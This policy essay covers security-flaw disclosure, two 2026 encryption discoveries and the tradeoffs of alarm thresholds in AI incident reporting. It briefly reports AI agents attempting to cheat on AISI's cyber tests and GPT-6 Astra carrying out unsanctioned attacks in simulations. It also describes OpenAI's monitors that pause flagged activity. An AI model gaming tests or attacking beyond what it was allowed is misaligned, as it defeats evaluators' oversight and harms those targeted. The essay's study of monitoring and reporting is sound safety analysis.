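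A central clearinghouse can recognize when several reports describe the same flaw and decide which repairs are most urgent, such as updating a hospital system before a video game. But its list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The NSA's involvement gives the clearinghouse expertise, but some companies may worry that the agency will learn of a flaw before the maintainer has fixed it. A published rule that maintainers must be told about flaws first would address that concern better than general assurances.

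### Two discoveries about encryption

Coordinated disclosure works best when one maintainer can issue one repair. It works less well for a weakness in an encryption method, because thousands of products may use the method and replacing it can take years. Two discoveries made public in the same week of 2026 show how differently developers and governments can handle such a weakness.

On November 30, Anthropic published four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new standards meant to resist quantum computers. One paper contained an attack, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. Its running time grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than the exponential time that cryptographers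 usually want an attack to require.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two of the new American standards. The panel expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. On December 3, NIST said it had also assessed the results and remained confident in its standards. Anthropic had published everything, so any cryptographer could check these judgements.

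The other discovery became public on December 2, when the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agency gave no details, so readers could not tell whether it meant Anthropic's papers. The next day the NCSC confirmed that the findings were separate from those papers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

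Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat required a quantum computer. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He referred to the NSA any questions about who had made it and why the details were secret.

The NSA and two other American agencies said jointly that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the risk could be serious but was not imminent or widespread, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026).

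The NSA's advice was more urgent than the NCSC's. The NSA told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, which calls for organisations to move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, but Martin quotes Whitehouse as insisting that the dates "aren't optional". About 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection, and people whose devices update automatically would get it without doing anything. The two positions are compatible because the NSA was addressing a small group of networks whose secrets may need to stay safe for decades. An adversary can record their encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a method becomes available.

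There are strong reasons to withhold the details while the affected systems remain in use, because publication would help attackers before most organisations could replace them. But network operators who do not know which algorithm is weak cannot decide which system to replace first, and outside cryptographers cannot check whether the officials have judged the danger correctly. These drawbacks are smaller than they would be for an ordinary flaw, because the recommended action is the same for every affected system.

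Announcing both within three days made the advice harder to follow. Organisations heard that they should move quickly to post-quantum methods and that an AI model had found a new attack on problems related to those methods. Whitehouse told journalists that the discoveries were "not in the same ballpark", which ended the confusion after a day. The NSA could have avoided the confusion by saying so in one sentence, without revealing anything about the algorithms.

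### Loose triggers and strict ones

An early, loose trigger catches more real dangers but raises more false alarms. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 evaluations involve a dangerous result. A loose trigger that catches 95% of these and goes off in 10% of the other cases would produce 19 true alarms and 98 false ones. A strict trigger that catches 70% and goes off in 1% of the other cases would produce 14 true alarms and about 10 false ones, but it would miss six dangerous results instead of one.

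Which is better depends on the costs. If p is the chance that an alarm is real, L the loss that an early warning would prevent and C the cost of responding to the alarm, the warning is worth sending when

p × L > C

A private message to a developer has very little downside, so it can be worthwhile even when p is small. The need to be certain is therefore a weak reason for the six days that passed before AISI contacted OpenAI. A public warning has a bigger downside, because many organisations may change their plans, and people may ignore the next warning if this one is wrong. Halting a model's development can have a bigger downside still.

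OpenAI's monitoring shows the burden of a low threshold for raising an alarm. The company estimated that its monitors use about 20% as much computing power as the work they monitor. When they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Treating an alarm as real until someone shows otherwise is sensible when a run can resume later with little loss. The company took a similar approach with users of Astra, and warned that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work.

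The main danger of a loose rule for outside reports is overload. If developers reported every shortcut an agent attempted, an agency could receive thousands of reports, and an important one might go unread for weeks. This is a realistic concern because AISI detected cheating attempts in 8% to 14% of runs on its own cyber tests. An agency can reduce the risk by asking for summaries of common events and individual reports of unusual ones.

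The failures of strict reporting thresholds are less visible, because nobody counts the warnings that were never sent. AISI's July incident would probably not have required a report under California's definition, even though AISI considered the behaviour new and serious enough to change how it tests models. Strict thresholds spare small companies and officials needless paperwork, but they exclude the near-misses from which evaluators learned most in 2026.

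Some results meet no reporting threshold, such as the AI Security Institute's September 28 finding about GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. The finding was evidence about how a model tends to behave, and none of the state laws requires anyone to report such evidence until the behaviour contributes to an incident. It also involved no new level of skill, no harm to outsiders and no software flaw to repair. The institute published it anyway, 25 days after the model's release.
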